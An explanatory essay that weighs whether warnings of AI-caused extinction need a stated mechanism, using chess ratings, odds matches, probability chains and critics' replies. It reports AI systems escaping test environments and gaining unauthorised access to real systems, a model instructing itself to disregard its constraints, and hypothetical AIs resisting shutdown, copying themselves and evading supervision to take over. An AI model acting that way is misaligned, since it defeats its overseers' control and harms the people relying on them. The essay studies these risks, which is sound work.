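# How exactly would AI kill everyone? Whether declining to answer has cost the AI risk case its credibility

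## What are people asking for when they ask how AI would kill everyone?

Some people who build artificial intelligence, and some who study it from outside, believe that more advanced systems could cause human extinction. People usually reply by asking how exactly that would happen. They want a mechanism, the steps by which AI would go from software to killing everyone. Some of those who warn of extinction refuse to give one, some offer an illustration, some argue that the steps do not matter, and some write out a full scenario. This exchange reached a mass audience in September 2026.

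On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from the AI company Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at its rival OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. In his thread, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy and research. He wrote that the people building it believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (IBTimes Australia, *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance above 10% within the next decade (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Two days after the resignation, the thread had over 150 million views (Forlini, *An ex-Anthropic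 researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, 2026).

Much of the coverage focused on what Coxon had left out. Axios urged members of Congress to pay attention but, in the same item, called the warnings "vague" and "impossible to validate or appraise". Forlini complained that the post contained no proof and no specific examples for regulators to act on, and cited the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused Coxon of "vagueposting". Others suspected marketing. Coxon replied, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his equity would vest. He more or less conceded the criticism that he hadn't explained the mechanism. Later in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), he wrote that he needed to "work on" explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, and added that "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey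 specific scenarios."

He had explained where the danger would come from. The thread predicted systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". He told CNN that current models pose no extinction risk because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, and that he feared a system that could improve itself faster than anyone could supervise it. But his account stops at a very capable system holding power and resources, and does not explain how eight billion people would then die.

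### The same question in 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Roose 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*).

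The statement was deliberately short, at 22 words. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who might disagree about the specific risks or about how to prevent them. Naming one route to extinction would probably have lost the signatories who feared a different one, so the breadth of the list depended on not saying how AI would cause extinction. Roose remarked that researchers who predict large disruptions from AI "sometimes stop short of explaining how".

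The following month the New York Times ran an explainer, which the Oman Observer reprinted as *How could AI destroy humanity?*. Its reporter found the recent warnings "notably light on details" and described a possible scenario. Companies and governments would give AI systems more and more autonomy and connect them to power grids, stock markets and weapons. The systems might do things nobody wanted, resist attempts to shut them down and copy themselves to keep running. The scenario ends with the sentence "From there, they could cause problems." Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, described a possible endpoint in which a machine runs society and people can no more turn it off than they could shut down the S&P 500. His example describes a loss of control but not how people would die. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen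 Institute for AI, told the same reporter that "hypothetical" was a polite word for what he thought of the subject.

Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, asked the question in earnest. "I have to admit, I don't get it," he wrote on Twitter in the week after the statement (Fox Business, *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'*). In *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, Ng (2023) listed the harms he did believe in, including bias, job displacement and concentration of power. He said he respected several of the signatories, asked readers to suggest people he should speak to, and promised to report back.

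Ng did so that Halloween, in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. The people he sought out had worried that a bad actor might use AI to create a bioweapon, or that AI might inadvertently drive humans to extinction, as humans have done to other species. Ng called their arguments "frustratingly vague and nonspecific" and wrote that they boil down to "it could happen". He added that he could no more disprove that than prove that radio waves from Earth will never lead hostile aliens here. A year later, in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he attributed scenarios of AI "taking over" more to science fiction than to science.

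His fullest treatment went to the US Senate, which held a forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, told the senators that he saw no "plausible path" to human extinction, and he also described what a satisfying answer would look like. The warner should list the steps that a catastrophe requires, estimate the probability of each, and multiply. He worked through an example covering the next 100 years:

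- One of the world's top AI systems picks a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 0.1%.
- Other leading AI systems fail to spot it and stop it: less than 1%.
- It gains the ability to kill every human: less than 1%.

Multiplying Ng's estimates gives one in ten million. He offered the calculation to illustrate a method and admitted that some of his assumptions were debatable. The inputs are his own guesses, and someone more worried about AI who put each step at 50% would get one in eight by the same method. The result also covers only one scenario, and Ng recommended separate calculations for others. Still, his request is fair, and few people who ask "how?" say so clearly what answer they would accept.

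### What the warners claim

The argument behind the warnings relies on a few terms. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and a misaligned AI pursues goals they did not intend. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems with little or no human help. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not they kill anyone.

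1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and recursive self-improvement could bring it quickly.
2. Nobody knows how to make sure that such a system is aligned. Hubinger's reply to Coxon included the admission that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan" for this.
3. A misaligned superintelligence would resist correction and shutdown and would gather resources, since most goals are easier to reach that way.
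4. It would plan, research and hack better than the people opposing it, so it would win. The result is an AI takeover.
5. People would then die, either because they stood in the way or because the system was using what they need to live.

The link between the last two steps deserves more attention than it usually gets. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the day after Coxon resigned, expects that people would "permanently lose control" of a superintelligence built without better alignment. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* quotes him as writing that if this happened, "most people could die". Christiano is worried about AI, but here he describes the deaths only as possible and does not say that everyone would die.

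Some fears about AI don't involve misalignment. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* divided the experts' concerns into humans losing control of powerful AI and humans using it as a weapon. The five steps describe loss of control. Much confusion about mechanisms starts when someone answers "how?" with a terrorist and a pathogen, which changes the subject to misuse.

### Five requests in one question

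"How would AI kill everyone?" can mean at least five different things, and a good answer to one may not satisfy someone who meant another.

On the plainest reading, people are asking what the physical cause of death would be. Journalists tend to answer this version of the question. The Los Angeles Times article covered nuclear war and engineered disease, and reported what researchers at RAND, a policy institute, concluded about both in 2025. Both means exist, but people currently control them. The researchers judged that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems, though this could change if AI entered the chain of decision. In their bioweapon scenario, humans oversaw and carried out the attack.

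So a listener may grant that weapons can kill and still wonder how software would get hold of any. People who warn about AI give two different answers. Coxon said the system would break in, or acquire power and resources for itself. Christiano said in an interview, which Fortune (2023) reported, that he did not expect AI to come "out of the blue"; he thought the most likely way to die was that people would first have deployed AI everywhere. On his account, access needs little explanation, because customers and governments will already have granted it. The danger then also depends on a change that people can watch and slow down. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, objects in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that such stories confuse intelligence with power. He points out that turning the planet into factories would require planning permission, and that opponents would go to court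 and block the bulldozers. His objection is strong against a newly built system that must get its way in the open, but much weaker against one that already controls planning decisions.

People are also asking why the system would want to kill everyone. "Want" here is shorthand for acting so as to bring about some result, and those who warn of the risk answer that the system could do this without hating anyone. In a thought experiment now more than twenty years old, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described an AI with the goal of making paper clips that converts the Earth, including its people, into paper clip factories. In his Senate statement, Ng used the example of an AI that cuts carbon emissions by removing the humans, and replied that today's systems are already smart enough to know that people want them to obey laws and avoid harm. They probably do know this, but alignment concerns what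 a system pursues, and knowing what people want does not guarantee that it will pursue it. In a misuse scenario, the human attacker supplies the motive.

Some people who ask how AI would kill everyone want to know why no one would survive. Many answers don't explain this. An event that killed nine people in ten would leave about 800 million alive, and Ng thought that killing every human would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable. Estimates of p(doom), a person's own probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction, add to the confusion because they refer to different catastrophes. Hubinger's 10% was for killing all humans, whereas Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% to things going "really, really badly", as Axios reported. The best reply from people who warn of extinction probably rests on Christiano's word "permanently". People who survive a weapon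 can rebuild unless a hostile system stays in control and can kill them later. If so, the case for literal extinction depends heavily on AI takeover, and misuse alone supports it only weakly.

The remaining request is for evidence that an outsider could check now. Forlini wanted emails, screenshots and named projects that someone could shut down. Those might prove that a company had been negligent, but they would not show that a superintelligence would kill anyone. Ng tried to persuade ChatGPT to "kill us all" and failed, according to Thubron's *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat*. His test covered only a 2023 chatbot, and Coxon and Hubinger both say that even the models of 2026 are not an extinction threat.

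Axios gives a more promising list of what AI would have to get much better at first: planning on its own over long periods, concealing what it does, evading human supervision, getting into systems that control things in the physical world, and resisting attempts to switch it off. Researchers can test for each of these. Axios also reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. However, Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in the summer of 2026 that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Those incidents are evidence about access and oversight, but not about whether anyone would survive a takeover.

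Ng's disappointment in 2023 is easier to understand once these requests are separated. The bioweapon answer described a physical means and a human motive. The comparison with extinct species suggested why an AI might kill without meaning to. Neither explained how an AI system would acquire the means, and he had asked for one connected path.

People who warn that AI could kill everyone respond to the question in four main ways. Some decline to answer because they consider an answer an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information, for example by helping someone do harm. Some give a stand-in example, a route chosen so that no one could act on it and not offered as a forecast. Others predict the outcome but not the path, claiming to know how a conflict with a superintelligence would end without knowing the steps. A few write a full scenario, such as *AI 2027* by the AI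 Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit.

| Response | Requests it answers | Requests it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None directly; it implies that the speaker knows of some physical means | Means and access, deliberately; also motive, survivors and evidence, which a speaker could usually discuss without danger |
| Stand-in example | Physical means, and often access, by showing one possible route | Motive and present evidence; survivors too, unless the example covers them |
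| Outcome without path | Motive, and in part why no one would survive, through claims about goals and relative ability | Means and access, by design; present evidence |
| Full scenario | Means, access, motive and survivors, for one story | How likely that story is; present evidence, except where its early steps have dates that readers can check |

Walsh sorted the popular scenarios from vaguest to most precise, and put the claim that AI will kill us by some unspecified route at the vague end. He finds it an annoying catch-22, because only a superintelligence could predict what a superintelligence would do, so asking a human is like asking the family dog to imagine thermonuclear war. He also thinks it is the least probable item on his list. Strictly, that cannot be right, because the claim is true whenever any particular route comes true. His complaint makes more sense as one about the reasons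 for believing the claim, since a listener has no steps to inspect and must decide whether the outcome can be foreseen without them.

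## Can the outcome be predicted when the path cannot?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, has defended predicting outcomes without knowing the path since 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he says he doesn't know what moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, would make. He can only guess at a good move, and he would make the same guess for a weaker grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. Yet he believes Kasparov is the better player, so he asks what that belief consists of.

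He expects the game to end in a winning position for Kasparov. He favours none of the vast number of such positions over the others, but his belief can still be tested, because a draw or a win for Mr. G would count against it. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more likely he thinks Kasparov is to win.

He says the same about a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he has never visited. He can't predict a single turn, yet he is sure enough of arriving to get into the car with a flight to catch. To be that sure, he has to know that the friend wants him to make the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know where the drive starts.

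Yudkowsky applied this to AI in a 2023 TED talk. He said he could not predict how a person would lose to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but he could predict who would win, and he expected the same of a conflict between humanity and a smarter AI. He made the case at length with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The book separates easy predictions from hard ones. For example, nobody can work out where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a warm drink, but anyone can say that the ice will melt. Soares doesn't claim to know the route or the date of the catastrophe. He told Martin Kaste of NPR that it "could be a couple of years, could be a dozen years".

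The ice cube and the chess game are different kinds of prediction, though. Ice melts because of what enormous numbers of molecules do on average, and no molecule has a goal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, similarly pointed out that nobody can predict each coin toss, but everyone can predict that many tosses will come out near half heads, even though the coin isn't intelligent. So the ice cube shows only that people can sometimes foresee an ending without the steps, which few critics would deny. The warning about AI depends on a claim about a skilled opponent with a goal, so chess is the better example to test.

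### The arithmetic of a chess prediction

Chess players can put numbers on Yudkowsky's belief about Kasparov. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on results. From the difference between two ratings, D, it calculates the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Equal players each have an expected score of 0.5. If the gap is 400 points, the power of ten is one tenth, and the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the gap is 800 points, the power of ten is one hundredth and the expected score is about 0.99. According to Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Magnus Carlsen reached the highest human rating, 2882, and the best engines are now rated above 3600. With a gap of at least 718 points, the engine's expected score is about 0.98.

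The calculation uses ratings, which sum up the results of earlier games, and doesn't involve any individual moves. It also works in reverse, since a score implies a rating gap. *GM Andrew Tang defends humanity against Leela Chess Zero*, published by Lichess, reports that the grandmaster took 4 points out of a possible 44 against an early version of the engine. Leela's share was 0.91, which is what the formula gives for a gap of 400. Tang won one game and drew six, so a favourite of that size sometimes fails to win.

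The formula gives near-certain predictions when the gap between two ratings is very large. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess*, titotal, a blogger rated about 1100, used it to estimate their chance of beating Stockfish 14, whose rating is estimated at 3549. The formula gave 1 in 1.3 million. titotal thought the real chance was even lower, roughly that of stumbling on a bug in the program. Nobody has played the millions of games needed to check, but few people would expect titotal to win.

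### What has to be true for this to work

The chess forecast is reliable because both players want to win, ratings measure their skill, the rules stay fixed, the two sides start with the same pieces, and a long record of past games shows how rating gaps relate to results. A conflict between AI and humanity would share few of these features.

Yudkowsky says explicitly that he can predict Kasparov's result because he knows Kasparov wants to win. Nobody knows what a misaligned AI would pursue, so those who warn about AI rely instead on the claim that almost any goal would lead it to gather resources. In terms of the airport story, the passenger has got into a car with an excellent driver whose destination he doesn't know. He can be confident that the driver will reach the destination, and fairly confident that it isn't his airport. To conclude that he will die, he would have to know something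 about nearly all the places such drivers go. Perhaps he does, but he can't infer it from the driver's skill.

A system that doesn't exist has no skill rating, so the argument makes the skill gap part of the definition of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* defends this assumption by arguing that AI progress doesn't stop at the human level. Chess supports this. Kasparov was rated 2795 when he lost to the computer Deep Blue, and engines are now rated about 800 points higher. But the size of the gap also matters. A player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of only 0.64 per game, and a system with a similar lead over humanity's combined efforts would be taking a big gamble if it attacked. In chess, the Elo formula converts a rating lead into an expected score, but nobody knows how to convert a lead in research or planning into a probability of winning a conflict.

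The real world also has no rulebook, and Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes things worse for people. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus's (2025) review of their book, recounts their comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The comparison shows well why the losing side might be unable to describe its own defeat, because the army's weapons would rely on science that nobody in 1825 had. As a forecast it assumes too much, since the modern army arrives with its weapons already built. A fairer comparison would be a modern officer who arrives in 1825 alone, with all his knowledge but no equipment. He might still change the course of a war, but it would take him a while, and people could imprison him in the meantime.

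Kraus shares Walsh's view that intelligence isn't the same as power, and lists several things that could hold an AI back. An AI might need slow physical experiments before it could build anything new. Companies and laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read a stronger system's messages for signs of a plot. Billions of other capable AI agents may also exist by the time there is a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side. If they are right, the extra agents would make things worse.

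People have never fought anything smarter than themselves, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect that humanity would not get a second try. So any forecast has to rely on comparisons. The only part of the chess comparison that people have tested at length is what happens when the stronger side starts with fewer pieces.

### Playing without a queen

A chess player can make a game against a much weaker opponent fairer by giving "odds", which means starting without some pieces. titotal used this to ask how large an advantage in resources makes up for a deficit in intelligence. When the chess engine Stockfish started without a rook, titotal needed about 20 games to get a draw and about 30 more to get a win. Without its queen, Stockfish could no longer reliably beat a player rated 1100. titotal argued that the reasoning people use to call an AI victory obvious would also have led them to call a Stockfish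 victory without its queen obvious, and they would have been wrong.

That result is out of date. Engines like Stockfish choose moves as if the opponent will always find the best reply. This makes them too cautious when they are a queen down, because every move loses against perfect play. Programmers have since trained versions of Leela to play at odds against a model of strong human players. These versions look for positions where people make mistakes, and they avoid trading pieces because being a piece down matters less on a crowded board. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs these bots on his home computers. The table combines results from Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) with those in Kaufman (2025), *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, which covers the matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz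 players.

| Leela starts without | Human opponents | Time for the human | Leela's result | Leela's share of points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 13 wins, 2 draws, 1 loss | 88% |
| A rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses | 68% |
| A rook | Grandmasters from the world top 50, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 75% |
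| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% |
| Its queen (the human gives up a knight) | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 points to 20 | 41% |

Nakamura's poor result was typical for a top player. *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (Guier, 2025) quotes Kaufman's figures for earlier games at knight odds, in which players from the world top 50 scored 4% over 80 games without a win. Kaufman also offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 games at queen-for-knight odds, a handicap that would normally make a master resign. Xiong did so, but no other grandmaster or international master managed it in more than 400 games at that speed. So skill can overcome a very large material deficit, which is a problem for the claim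 that humanity is safe simply because it holds all the resources.

Chess games played at odds don't settle the argument for either side, because every handicap has a rating at which the human breaks even. Leela's team puts that rating at about 2400 for a rook and 2600 for a knight in slow games. More time helps the human a lot. The team estimates that Leela at rook odds performs about 600 points better against people playing blitz than against people with 90 minutes on the clock. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a slow match against Leela at knight odds, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, though it wasn't easy. These results are hard to apply to a conflict with AI, because Leela moved at blitz speed in Jerusalem while its opponents thought for an hour or more. In a real conflict the AI would think faster than people, so a long contest would help them only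 if they used the time to coordinate, cut the system off or build better defences.

People trying to survive an AI need only avoid losing, which is easier than winning, at least in chess. Pablo Ignacio Restrepo, an amateur who posted in the same discussion as Kaufman, played 14 games at rook odds, drawing five and winning none. In some of the draws, he closed the position and shuffled his king between two squares until the game ended by repetition. Xiong's rivals also found that Leela would usually allow a repetition when it was far behind. But unlike a drawn game, a stand-off with a superintelligence would continue for as long as the system was running, and the system could keep improving.

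The odds bots also had a lot of practice. By December 2025 they had played over a million games, and their developers had adjusted them over two years. An AI system that tried to take over would not get to rehearse against the whole of humanity, though it would have read a great deal of what people have written, which may be a partial substitute.

A bigger difference is how much the stronger side starts with. Leela without its queen still controls fifteen pieces. A newly built AI has no pieces in that sense, because people own the factories, laboratories and weapons. In chess, a lone king cannot give checkmate, however skilled the player. The real world has no such rule and is arguably closer to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess, in which players can use the pieces they capture. An AI could likewise gain money, computers and helpers that started on the human side. Still, Christiano's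 account suggests that how much an AI would control at the start depends on how much people have already given it, so the forecast of the outcome depends partly on the path.

### Soares and Xing on whether the details matter

This disagreement appeared in a CNN article that Scripps News carried in September 2026. The reporter asked how software would use the usual candidates, including bioweapons, robots and nuclear weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that nuclear facilities are not connected to the public internet. Soares offered some possibilities but, in the reporter's summary, he and other prominent doomsayers regard the details as beside the point, because an AI that had improved itself would find methods that no human has thought of. He said his concern was "the sort of AI that can start from almost nothing" and end up with its own nuclear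 weapons or something more advanced.

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, called such appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He said they were fine for a casual conversation or perhaps a debate, but that policy and legislation need a "chain of physical evidence" and consequences that people can measure. He also argued that knowing how a dangerous thing works is far from being able to make it, because the order and conditions of each step have to be right. Chemical weapons are rare even though their designs are public, because laws and police control the supply chains.

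Xing's physical objection seems the stronger of the two. The objection is that some obstacles can't be overcome by thinking alone, and a chess engine never meets one. Soares can reply that a superintelligence would find a way around them, but that is the claim in dispute. Chess gives the least support to the "almost nothing" part of his position, since none of the odds matches came anywhere near it. Christiano's version, in which people have already deployed AI everywhere, would be much easier to defend.

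Whether Xing is right about policy depends on which policy he means. Someone who wants to protect laboratories or power grids has to know which routes to block, so a forecast without a path is useless to them. But Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would monitor high-performance AI chips and end research towards superintelligence. Such a treaty would act before any route began, so it wouldn't require knowing the route. It would also be enormously expensive, so its supporters have to persuade governments that the gap in ability will be large and that a safer, cheaper defence will fail. Anyone who says that a superintelligence would win whatever people did is asserting both points without giving officials a way to check either.

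### Is strategy worth as much outside chess?

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman object to the comparison for a different reason. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, they accept that AI will become far better than people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science. They doubt that this leads to a takeover, because they think an AI with long-term plans of its own would face people who use other AI systems as tools. Those tools would have short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge, and people could check the results. Barak and Edelman argue that humanity would lose control only if AIs with long-term goals dominated every other kind in several key areas.

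They don't expect that, because skill at processing information helps less as plans get longer. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a sophisticated model easily beats a simple one over a few days, but its lead shrinks as the forecast extends, until neither does better than a rule of thumb. They think companies and countries are similar, because too many people react to each other for anyone to plan many moves ahead. They also cite Swedish army test scores, on which chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. If leaders succeeded through raw cognitive ability, they say, the people at the top should have come from the top 0.1%.

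In response to the version on the forum LessWrong, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Vanessa Kosoy argued that the comparison with chaotic systems doesn't hold for technology and resources. These have kept growing rather than settling into a steady state, so a planner who is better at accumulating them can build up a lead over a long period. Barak and Edelman answered that a simple rule usually captures the predictable part of the future best, and that the rest is noise that complicated plans handle badly. Kosoy's point seems stronger for research and production, where gains add up, while theirs seems stronger for elections or alliances.

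Another commenter responded to the Swedish figures by arguing that if chief executives also need charisma or luck, choosing them for those qualities will lower their average test score, even if extra intelligence helps at every level. The figures also cover only the range of human ability, so they can't show what happens far beyond it. Yet another commenter, writing as an imaginary Yudkowsky, pointed out that an AI with no advantage in long-term strategy could stick to short, simple plans in fields where it does have an advantage, such as hacking. This is probably the most damaging reply, since Barak and Edelman concede that AI will be better than people at hacking. They would say that defenders will have AI tools too, and that checking work is generally easier than producing it.

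So a lot depends on whether the tools keep doing what people ask. A commenter complained that ChatGPT didn't do this reliably, and the concern looks more serious now. In the week of the CNN article, OpenAI announced more cases of misalignment in its models, including one in which an unreleased model generated an instruction to itself to "disregard its normal constraints". One incident doesn't show that the tools would stop working for people in a conflict, but Barak and Edelman's defence requires systems that are both powerful and dependable, and so far power has been easier to achieve than dependability.

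Chess gives their argument little support. They mention in a footnote that teams of a human and an engine used to beat engines playing alone, but there seem to have been no major tournaments of that kind since AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. They therefore have to argue that running a country is more like forecasting the weather than playing chess. If so, they have weakened the prediction that AI would win, but they have not shown that people would. An AI victory, nearly certain in chess, would then depend on how large an advantage AI had, and in which fields.

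### Which of the five requests this answers

Comparing AI to Kasparov at chess doesn't explain how it would physically kill everyone. Yudkowsky would say that this omission is deliberate, and on the cause of death he has a fair case, because a person can expect to lose to Stockfish without knowing which piece will deliver checkmate.

An AI's initial access does matter to the forecast, because odds matches show that the stronger side's starting resources can change the result. A forecaster who declines to say what an AI would control at the outset leaves out one of the inputs.

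Chess takes the wish to win for granted, so an AI's motive has to be argued for separately. In the CNN article, Soares argued that escaped AIs with no concern for people, and any goal that more computers would help with, would by default make the world one that people can't survive in. Whether he is right depends on what such systems would end up pursuing, and evidence about their skill can't settle that.

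The chess comparison helps most with the question of survivors, because a stronger player who stays in the game can answer each attempt at a comeback. But checkmate often leaves most of the loser's pieces on the board. The comparison therefore supports a forecast of AI takeover, and a forecast that everyone dies needs a further argument about what the AI does after it wins.

The argument also gives an outsider nothing to check today. It does suggest measuring how well AI systems do against capable people who start with more resources and have time to think. Chess players have collected such results for two years, and these have surprised both sides.

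## Does a claim of catastrophe need a stated mechanism to deserve belief?

Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, has another objection to the extinction warnings besides the one about air-gapped nuclear facilities. She told CNN, in the article that Scripps News carried, that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or else they start to resemble religious arguments. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. The philosopher Karl Popper proposed this test in the 1930s to distinguish science from everything else.

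The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does fairly well by that test, since it would be false if someone built a superintelligence and people lived through it. But the decisive experiment would require building the superintelligence that the book warns against. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an essay in New Scientist, says people often dismiss the concern because no safe experiment can settle whether an AI would kill everyone. The lack of a safe experiment is not evidence for or against the claim, so anyone who believes it needs some other reason.

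One such reason would be the expertise of the people giving the warning. But Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* endorses a point made by Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, that most insiders who predict doom know very little about the fields they expect the extinction event to come from. Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told CNN much the same about nuclear weapons. This lack of expertise matters most when a warning leaves out the mechanism. A virologist can check a stated route that involves a disease. Without a stated route, listeners have to trust the judgement of a speaker who is usually an expert only on AI.

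### Cowen's missing model and Thorstad's missing step

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, wants people who think AI will destroy humanity to publish a formal model. He made the demand on the EconTalk podcast. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, they "need to make a more convincing case". *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk*, a reply written for sceptical economists, quotes him as saying that after some 20 years of serious discussion "there isn't a single model done". He wanted to see the assumptions and argue about them.

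At least one piece of work already met part of that demand. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had broken the case into six premises and given each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones held. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), they run roughly as follows:

1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced skills, make plans and understand their strategic position (65%).
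2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build aligned ones than misaligned ones that people still want to deploy (40%).
4. Some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people in high-impact ways (65%).
5. This will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered (40%).
6. That will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to about 5%. He called the estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Andrew Ng later asked for this kind of calculation, and anyone can change a number and see how the result changes. An economist wouldn't call it a model, though, because it doesn't derive behaviour from incentives and there are no data to fit it to.

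A commenter in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* argued that asking for data goes too far. Ten million years ago, no model tested against data could have shown that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten the descendants of ground sloths. The two lived on different continents, and a sloth could crush a chimpanzee. Foreseeing the danger would have required speculative stories about weapons. The example shows that a real catastrophe can happen without a data-tested model to predict it. But an observer who believed every speculative story of that kind would also have expected many extinctions that never came.

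Cowen has also argued that the future of AI is too uncertain to predict. Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that "we have no idea what will happen" doesn't imply "so it will be fine". He is right, but uncertainty doesn't imply a 90% chance of doom either. In 2026, according to the Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, Cowen and hundreds of others signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, so the disagreement is over what would happen next rather than over AI's abilities.

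In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad examines attempts to prove that AI systems will tend to seek power. He argues that showing some resources are useful for many different goals does not show that a system would pursue them so far that humanity permanently lost control. The argument for extinction needs the second claim, but its supporters have mostly argued for the first. In Carlsmith's list, the gap falls around the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith at least gives this step a probability, so a reader who finds it unsupported can lower his 40%.

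### The argument in "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, made the charge of untestability at greater length. They founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate human work, and they say they wrote the essay because their critics think the company will destroy the world. So they have an obvious interest in the answer, though that doesn't make their argument wrong. Their target is Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and the argument can be put in five premises and a conclusion:

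1. Nobody needs to produce an unfriendly superintelligence to make the case, but a prediction about one is credible only if it follows from a theory that has evidence behind it.
2. To have evidence behind it, the theory must make predictions about AI systems that already exist, and those predictions must be able to fail.
3. Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is that current training methods produce "alien" preferences, unlike those of people. It makes no such predictions, because they count bad behaviour as support and dismiss good behaviour as role-play.
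4. Their theoretical argument, a comparison with evolution, fails. Natural selection can change only the genome, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI models, adjusts every parameter in the network directly.
5. AI will become powerful gradually, so engineers will get many attempts to fix problems, rather than the single try that the book describes.
6. The claim that superintelligence will kill everyone therefore has almost no evidential support and is a poor guide for policy.

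The critics never ask in this argument how the AI would kill people. One of the three parts of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells a story in which a fictional AI called Sable defeats humanity, but they mention it only as a sign that the book relies on fiction. A better account of the killing wouldn't persuade them, because they doubt that the AI would have a motive.

The first premise seems right. In the replies to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter objected that arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. But those arguments still depend on premises about what training does to a system's goals, which is a question of fact.

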